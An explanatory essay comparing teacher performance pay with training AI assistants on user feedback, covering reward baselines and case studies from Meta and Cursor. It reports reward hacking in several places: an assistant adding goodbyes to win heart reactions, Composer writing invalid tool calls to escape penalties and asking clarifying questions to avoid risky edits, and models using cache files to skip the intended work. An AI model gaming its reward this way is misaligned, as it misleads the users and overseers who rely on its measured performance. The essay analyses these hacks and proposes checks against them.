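Few states built a system like the one in Washington, D.C. *Revisiting the Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) found that in most of the 24 states it examined, fewer than 1% of teachers received the lowest rating. Teachers had little reason to change when that rating was so unlikely. Washington also paid teachers for good results, and it could attract better replacements than many rural districts can. Bleiberg and colleagues list political opposition, local control of schools and the lack of higher pay among the likely reasons the state reforms failed.

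They also found little evidence that states with more rigorous designs did better, so weak designs are a less likely explanation for the result. But if no state had anything close to Washington's combination of dismissals and raises, comparing states can't show what that combination would do. The safest reading is that strong consequences can work in a district willing and able to enforce them, and that passing a law requiring evaluations is not enough.

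Value-added bonuses without the threat of dismissal also have a poor record. *Teacher Pay for Performance* (Springer, Ballou and colleagues, 2010) describes a Nashville experiment in which randomly chosen mathematics teachers could earn up to $15,000 a year for high value added. Over three years, their students did no better overall than those of the other teachers in the experiment.

### Pay for percentile

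Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal designed a reward meant to be harder to game, which they set out in *Pay for Percentile* (2012). Each student joins a comparison set of students elsewhere who started the year with the same test record and have similar classmates. At the end of the year, everyone takes a new test, and each student gets a percentile rank within the set. The teacher's bonus is

> bonus = fixed rate × average percentile of the teacher's students

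Suppose a girl starts the year among the weakest 5% of students in the state. She is compared only with students who started equally far behind, so with an average teacher she can expect to finish around the 50th percentile of that set. If results within the set have a standard deviation of 0.5 and better teaching raises hers by 0.1, she can expect to move to about the 58th percentile. The bonus has no cutoff that would make some students count more than others, so a strong student who gains the same amount in an equally varied set adds the same to it.

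A student's percentile is the share of contests the student wins against the others in the set, so the teacher in effect competes for a small prize in each contest. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable prize leads teachers to put the right amount of effort into each student. One condition is that the contests are fair, meaning that students in the same set would do equally well with equal teaching.

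Because only the ranking matters, the scheme doesn't need scores that are comparable from year to year. Ordinary value-added models need comparable scores, which testing companies usually produce by repeating questions or keeping to a familiar format. Teachers can then raise scores by drilling students on old tests. Barlevy and Neal would write an entirely new test each year and use a separate test, with no consequences for anyone, to track whether students are learning more over time. A gap between the two would show how much of the improvement was specific to the rewarded test.

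The average percentile in a set is always about 50, so the total cost of the bonuses is known in advance. There is no fixed standard for the authorities to raise if every teacher improves. But the ratchet can persist within a school. A fifth grader whose high score came from a very good fourth-grade teacher joins a stronger comparison set, and will probably fall in rank as the gain fades. This doesn't affect a fourth-grade teacher with an individual bonus, but it can reduce the bonus of a school that receives one for all its grades.

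Teachers can still game the measure in other ways. They can alter answer sheets, which raises a percentile as easily as a score. They can also gain by getting students with unrecorded advantages, or by keeping students who have had a bad year away from the test. They still get no reward for teaching untested subjects. Teachers in the same school may refuse to help one another if their students are compared with each other, so the comparison students should come from other schools.

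Field experiments on paying teachers by percentile have given mixed results. *Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2019) found that, in 216 schools in western China, teachers paid by percentile got better results than teachers paid for their class's average score or average gain, and that students of all levels benefited. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared percentile pay in Tanzania with simple payments for each student who reached a set level of skill. Both raised test scores, and the simpler payments worked at least as well. Teachers can easily see what it takes to get a child past a known level, but a percentile depends on the results of students they will never meet.

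## Training AI models on deployment outcomes

Rewards in reinforcement learning change the model directly, whereas a bonus gives a teacher a reason to change. After each batch of outputs, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Most methods use the adjusted outcome, called the advantage, instead of the raw reward.

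### Why a wrong baseline does less harm here

Suppose a coding assistant answers a request with output *y*, which it had probability *p*(*y*) of writing. The basic update, which Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, take as their starting point, is

> change in weights = step size × (reward − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*y*)

where *b* is the baseline and ∇ log *p*(*y*) is the direction in which to move the weights to make *y* more likely. Averaged over everything the model might have written, the baseline contributes

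> Σ *p*(*y*) × *b* × ∇ log *p*(*y*) = *b* × Σ ∇*p*(*y*)
>
> = *b* × ∇(Σ *p*(*y*)) = *b* × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore doesn't affect the expected update, as long as it is independent of the output the model happened to write. It does affect how much the updates vary.

For example, suppose the assistant is equally likely to patch some faulty code or rewrite it. Patches succeed 80% of the time and rewrites 60%. If a single weight controls the choice, ∇ log *p* is +0.5 for a patch and −0.5 for a rewrite. The average update is then 0.05 in favour of patching, whatever the baseline.

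| Baseline | Average update | Standard deviation of one update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 (much too low) | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 (the true success rate) | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Training without a baseline takes about 3.5 times as many outputs to reach the same precision as training with the right one. If the baseline is wrong, training needs more data but still moves the model towards patching.

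A teacher gets a low score if the baseline for the class is too high, but too high a baseline for a request lowers the score of every possible answer by the same amount, so the comparison between answers stays fair. Each request is in effect a small randomised experiment, because the model draws its answer by chance, using only the text it is given. A patient user and an impatient user who send identical requests therefore have the same chance of getting any given answer.

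This protects comparisons between answers to the same request, but not between model versions. It also fails if the baseline uses anything that happened after the answer.

### When sorting returns

Companies often train on stored conversations with earlier versions of the model. If the old version chose a patch over a rewrite 20% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, the logs contain too few patches to represent the new version. The company can correct for this by giving each logged patch a weight of 3 (60/20) and each rewrite a weight of 0.5 (40/80), but only if it knows the old probabilities. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store these probabilities when the model writes the answer, because recalculating them later may give different numbers.

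In a long task, they correct each step this way but not the steps that led up to it, which still come from the old version. They therefore discard the whole task if the model's probabilities have changed too much since then. In one of their tests, accuracy kept rising with this rule but stopped improving after about 4,000 updates without it. Neither correction helps if users chose which version to use, since the users of each version may then differ in ways the logs don't record.

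Some companies train models on logs without calculating rewards. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding assistant to suggest the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually left where it had made a suggestion. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Some of this rise might come from shorter suggestions, because the method trims the code to a piece that a programmer can check in seconds. GitHub, which makes a rival assistant, warns in *The road to better completions* that a heavy focus on acceptance can favour short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the suggested code stays in the file.

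Sorting can also enter through a reward model, which predicts how users will react to an answer. Developers fit it to the reactions of many users, who did not receive their answers at random. Suppose a fifth of messages go to contented users, who give a heart to 0.3% of them, while other users give one to 0.05%, for an average of 0.1%. If 60% of the messages containing "bye" go to contented users, those messages get hearts 0.2% of the time, twice the average, even if the word has no effect on anyone. A reward model that can't distinguish contented users from others will then score messages higher for containing "bye". No baseline can remove this error, because it is in the reward and differs from one answer to another.

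The third problem is that some outcomes go unrecorded for reasons related to the answer. If failures are less likely to be recorded than successes, an answer that often fails will look better than it is.

### One answer to each request

GRPO, a popular method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Because that average includes each answer's own reward, the expected update shrinks by a quarter when there are four answers. Leaving the answer's own reward out of its baseline avoids this. Neither version is possible in most deployments, because a user, such as a customer with a billing dispute, gets one answer and reacts to it once.

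The simplest replacement is the average reward over the whole batch of requests. Hu and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems. For each update, the model trained with the batch average wrote one answer to each of 128 problems, and the other model wrote four answers to each of 32. Using the batch average lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose success rates average 60% and have a standard deviation of 20 points across requests. Even with a perfect baseline, luck leaves a variance of 0.20 in each adjusted outcome. Using the batch average as the baseline adds 0.04, because it ignores how hard each request is. Using the average of three other answers to the same request adds 0.20 / 3, or 0.07, because an average of only three answers is noisy. The batch average is slightly better here. If most requests were either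 very easy or nearly impossible, with a standard deviation of 40 points, the batch average would add 0.16 and the three other answers only 0.03.

When failures are longer than successes, a batch average that counts every word equally gives the failures more weight. If half of the answers succeed in 100 words and half fail in 300, the failures have three times the weight of the successes. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, this imbalance made answers longer and longer until 45% hit the length limit. Averaging within each answer first, so that every answer counts equally, solved the problem.

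A company can also train a model to predict the reward from the request and use that prediction as the baseline, much as a school predicts a test score from a student's record. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that such a baseline, with one answer per request, matched or beat a baseline computed from several answers to the same request.

All these tests used tasks that a computer or a written rubric could grade. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use. Its assistants worked through a stream of about 2,000 office tasks or 1,800 research tasks, and a simulated user scored each result once. Tan and colleagues argue that the missing baseline is only part of the problem, because a low score on a single poor attempt doesn't show the model what a better attempt would look like.

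One solution is to save a copy of the files before each task and have the model try the task seven more times in private. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback on the first attempt into a list of criteria, then grades the private attempts against them. Training uses only these grades, each compared with the seven attempts' average grade.

The table shows results for a small Gemma model. The live gain is the average improvement over the untrained model during the stream, and the final score is the average after the stream on new tasks of the same kind. REINFORCE++ trains only on the attempts the user scored.

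| | Research: live gain | Research: final score | Office: live gain | Office: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| One scored attempt (REINFORCE++) | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Seven private attempts | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

The frozen grader gave higher scores than the user did. This does no harm if it raises the scores of all seven attempts equally, because subtracting their average removes the difference. But adding the user's score to the group would make the first attempt look worse than it was, so Tan and colleagues leave that score out. Subtracting the average doesn't remove extra points given only to particular attempts, and the model will learn whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

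In a shorter test, the method still beat training without user feedback when 80% of the feedback was misleading. This suggests that the method can tolerate careless users, but also that much of the learning comes from the task description and the model's own grading. The simulated user had a detailed marking scheme, which few real users have.

### Shrunken baselines in training

When a company can afford a few answers to each prompt, it can combine their average with the batch average. Zeng and colleagues give most weight to whichever is less noisy. For a large batch,

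> baseline = (1 − *λ*) × average of the other answers to this prompt + *λ* × average over other prompts
>
> *λ* = *v* / (*v* + *s*)

where *v* is the noise variance of the first average and *s* is the variance of true success rates across prompts. This is the shrinkage formula for teachers' scores, with *λ* equal to one minus the reliability. In the example with a standard deviation of 20 points, *v* is 0.067 and *s* is 0.04, so *λ* is 0.63. The error variance of the baseline falls to 0.025, compared with 0.04 and 0.067 for the two averages alone.

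Because both averages leave out the answer being scored, shrinking the baseline in this way reduces the noise in training and keeps the expected update correct, unlike shrinking a teacher's score, which makes the score biased.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V₀.₅*, shrink towards a prediction instead. A separate model looks at how the assistant did on 256 other prompts and predicts its success on this one. The assistant then writes four answers, each worth +1 if right and −1 if wrong. If their average is close to the prediction, the prediction becomes the baseline. If not, the baseline moves part of the way towards the average:

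> weight on the answers' average = *d* / (*d* + 1/*k*), where *d* = (average − prediction)² − 1/*k*, or 0 if that is negative

and *k* is the number of answers. Suppose the prediction is an 80% success rate, which is 0.6 on this scale. If three of four answers are right, their average is 0.5 and the baseline stays at 0.6. If only two are right, the average is 0, *d* is 0.11 and the baseline falls to 0.42. The disagreement also prompts the system to collect more answers, up to 16.

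Zhang and colleagues found that training with four or eight answers per prompt beat GRPO with sixteen, but training with one or two failed. They explain that with so few answers, chance alone makes the system reject good predictions too often. The formula also lets an answer affect its own baseline. With one answer and a prediction of 0.6, a wrong answer, scored −1, lowers the baseline to −0.38, so its penalty is 0.62 instead of 1.6. This roughly halves the expected update for that prompt, while a prompt with a predicted success rate of 50% keeps its full update.

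A company that gets one answer per request could avoid this by using the prediction alone. The prediction is made before the answer, so its errors only add noise.

### Meta's heart reactions

In a Meta experiment that based the reward on users' heart reactions, Han and colleagues fitted a reward model to a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They first checked it on ten versions of Meta's assistant, and its average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. But Meta had not trained any of the ten to win hearts, so the check could not show whether the predictions would stay accurate after such training. The studies that found teachers' scores predictive have the same weakness, since little depended on those scores at the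 time.

Han and colleagues then trained three new versions, all with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The second and third versions got 9.7% and 28% more hearts in the A/B test, but their helpfulness scores, from a reward model that Meta had fitted to expert judgements, fell by 4% and 16%. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop.

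The new versions were more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the second version and 2.8% in the third. The third version sometimes said goodbye in reply to every message. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the term used when a trained model games its measure.

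The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase. About 2 more messages in 100 contained one, so even if a goodbye doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. But the new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which may have shortened conversations. If one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and the average conversation has ten assistant messages, 0.1% of those messages get a heart. If conversations shrink to eight messages, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% increase with no extra hearts. Counting hearts per user would avoid this distortion.

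Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. But the 28% gain in the rate of hearts was only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that gain would increase the odds by only about 0.02%.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

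Cursor first trained a model on its users' behaviour to improve Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. It later extended the method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs a set of standard tests. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being trained, and logs from older versions cause little trouble.

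In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Response time also fell by 10.3%, and faster answers may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

They also describe two hacks. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions Composer writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

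The baseline matters when training leaves out broken calls. Suppose the baseline is the batch average, a 60% success rate, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt has an expected adjusted outcome of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, while a broken call gets 0. Training will therefore make broken calls more common on every task that is harder than average. If the baseline for this task were 20%, a genuine attempt would also get 0 on average, and broken calls would have no advantage. An inaccurate baseline is harmless only if training counts every outcome. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

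The second hack was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of requests that led to an edit would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward. The share then stabilized.

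This hack can even improve a quality measure, such as the share of edits that users keep. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 80 are easy and 20 are risky. Users keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 40% on risky ones, for a total of 80 out of 100. If the assistant asks a question instead of making an edit in every risky case, users keep 72 out of 80. The share kept rises from 80% to 90%, but users get less done.

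### Whether real users make hacks easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues admit that training on real use gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but the hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users want.

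Cursor's own account only modestly supports the claim. Engineers found the clarifying questions by watching the share of requests that led to edits, which they could have done in a simulation. Cursor has also caught hacks in simulated tasks, with help from automated monitoring tools. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two, both from exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, the model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file, and in the other it reconstructed a library from its compiled version.

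Users are unlikely to report a hack that works by pleasing them. Meta's users gave the most hearts to the model version with the most visible hack, its goodbyes, which researchers found by reading conversations. Similarly, GPT-4o's flattery had passed an A/B test because users liked it.

Users can't report failures they can't see. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models worked by day and learned each night from conversations where a separate model judged that the user had approved. In a customer-service test, simulated customers asked for things like a flight cancellation but couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done it. Many sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed. As a result, 80% of the conversations the models learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

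Part of that fall had another cause, because models trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, and performance on other tasks got worse. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The 80% is stronger evidence, though real customers might be less polite than simulated ones.

Feedback worked better in a simulated shop, where the user knew whether the purchase was right, but only if the judge distinguished approval from politeness. One judge counted "thank you so much for trying" as praise, and three of the five models that learned from it soon stopped buying anything. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with a stricter judge stayed close to those that learned from the true outcome. They then declined too, perhaps because clear approval was so rare that they had little to learn from.

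Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible where users can check the result quickly and the company records their dissatisfaction. Programmers can see that a tool call failed or that the assistant keeps asking questions. They are less likely to notice an error in the code that doesn't show up until the following month.

Some outcomes are also harder to fake. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads and learns from their outcomes. In a 160-day A/B test, it raised the number of customers who bought by 4.7% in one Chinese province and 8.7% in another, though the first result was barely significant. The system chooses whom the sales staff should call but never speaks to customers, so it has few ways to produce a sale other than finding someone willing to buy.

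### The same tricks in schools and hospitals

Composer's broken tool calls resemble the suspensions that schools handed out during testing periods, because both removed likely failures from the average. An AI company can fix this much more easily. Cursor still had the discarded examples and could count them, while researchers who wanted to count the patients that New York's surgeons turned away needed Medicare records of everyone who had a heart attack.

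The clarifying questions are closer to a surgeon's decision not to operate on a frail patient. Both can be the right choice, so penalizing every instance equally would do harm. The remedy, as with hospitals, is to score every case and credit the assistant for the whole task, including what happens after its question. The two cases differ in that a programmer can answer the question and have the edit a minute later, while a patient whom one surgeon refuses may never find another.

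Meta's goodbyes loosely resemble what happened in Chicago, where teachers raised scores on the test that counted but younger students did no better on the test that didn't count. Drilling at least teaches students to answer the questions on that test, but a goodbye gives the user nothing. It was rewarded mainly because the reward model scored goodbyes as if they caused contentment, when they were only a sign of it. Teachers also know when they are drilling, whereas nobody at Meta decided that the assistant should say goodbye more often, so there was nobody to question or discipline.

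In Cursor's simulated task, recovering the code from the cache file was cheating only because the exercise was meant to teach the model to write the code itself. A programmer who recovered lost code from a cache at work would deserve thanks.

A school may game its value-added score by holding back this year to keep next year's baseline low. The updates described here give an AI model no such incentive, because they reward it only for the current task. That could change if a company rewarded the model for its results over many months.

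A model's hacks also spread faster than a surgeon's, and can be removed faster. A surgeon who avoids risky patients affects one practice, while a new version of Composer reaches its users within hours. But Cursor can withdraw a version the same day, whereas New York could not bring back the surgeons who had left.

### A design for one coding assistant

Suppose a company wants to train a coding assistant on whether users keep its edits. The company updates the model once a day and gives each edit a reward of 1 if most of it is still in the project after 24 hours, and 0 if not. Waiting longer makes the outcome a better measure of quality, but it also means the edit came from an older version of the model. With a week's delay, the company would be training on edits from a version seven updates old.

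The company first randomly selects two groups of users for a four-week test. One group gets the newest version each day, and the other stays on the version from the start of the month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 61% in the share of edits users keep, the company would need about 37,000 independent requests per group. If each user sends 20 requests and the correlation between two requests from the same user is 0.1, the company would need about 109,000 requests per group, or about 5,400 users.

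Before the test begins, the company fits the baseline to last month's requests, then keeps it unchanged. The baseline uses only information available before the assistant replies, such as task type, programming language, project size and how often this user has kept past edits. A bug fix in a large project might have a baseline of 0.45, so a kept edit scores +0.55 and a deleted one −0.45. Refitting the baseline every day would not harm training, but it would hide progress. If the assistant improved by 5 points and the baseline rose with it, the average adjusted outcome would stay at zero.

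Every request for a change to the code then gets an outcome. A broken tool call, a crash or an abandoned task counts as 0. If the assistant asks a question, the company waits until the task ends to record the outcome, which is also 0 if the user never replies. The assistant can therefore never do better by making an outcome disappear. Some users stop replying only because they were called away, but this adds only noise unless it happens more often after some answers than others.

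Suppose the company knows whether users kept the edit for 92% of requests to the new version and 98% of requests to the old. Among those requests, users kept 66% of the new version's edits and 62% of the old version's. If the company counts the missing outcomes as failures, the rates fall to 60.7% and 60.8%, and the new version no longer has a 4-point lead. The company would need to find out why more outcomes are missing for the new version before releasing it.

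A placebo outcome, one the assistant can't affect, can reveal missing records even when the company doesn't know where the losses occur. One example is whether a project passed its automated tests the day before the request. If the project had passed for 70% of the old version's recorded requests and 75% of the new version's, and chance can't explain the gap, records of the new version's hard cases are probably going missing. Users may also bring harder tasks to an assistant they have come to trust, which could also create a gap, so the company should compare only each user's first request in the trial.

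A similar check works on reward models. Meta could have fitted a second model to predict, from only the words of the assistant's latest message, whether the user had given a heart earlier in the conversation. That message can't have caused an earlier heart. If "bye" predicted earlier hearts as well as later ones, the word was probably more common in conversations with contented users, and its high reward came from that sorting.

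Finally, the design includes a measure that is never part of the reward. Each month, experienced programmers review a random sample of edits without knowing which version wrote them, and count those with a serious fault, including errors that the code hides. About 1,000 edits from each version are enough to detect a rise in the share with serious faults from 10% to 14%. The company also records how many edits survive for 90 days. This takes too long for daily training, but it can show later whether the 24-hour outcome was a good guide.

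If users keep more edits while reviewers find more faults, the company should stop updating the model and read the edits with the highest rewards. It can use the reviewers' findings to repair the reward, but it should not make their verdicts part of the reward, or it will need a new check.
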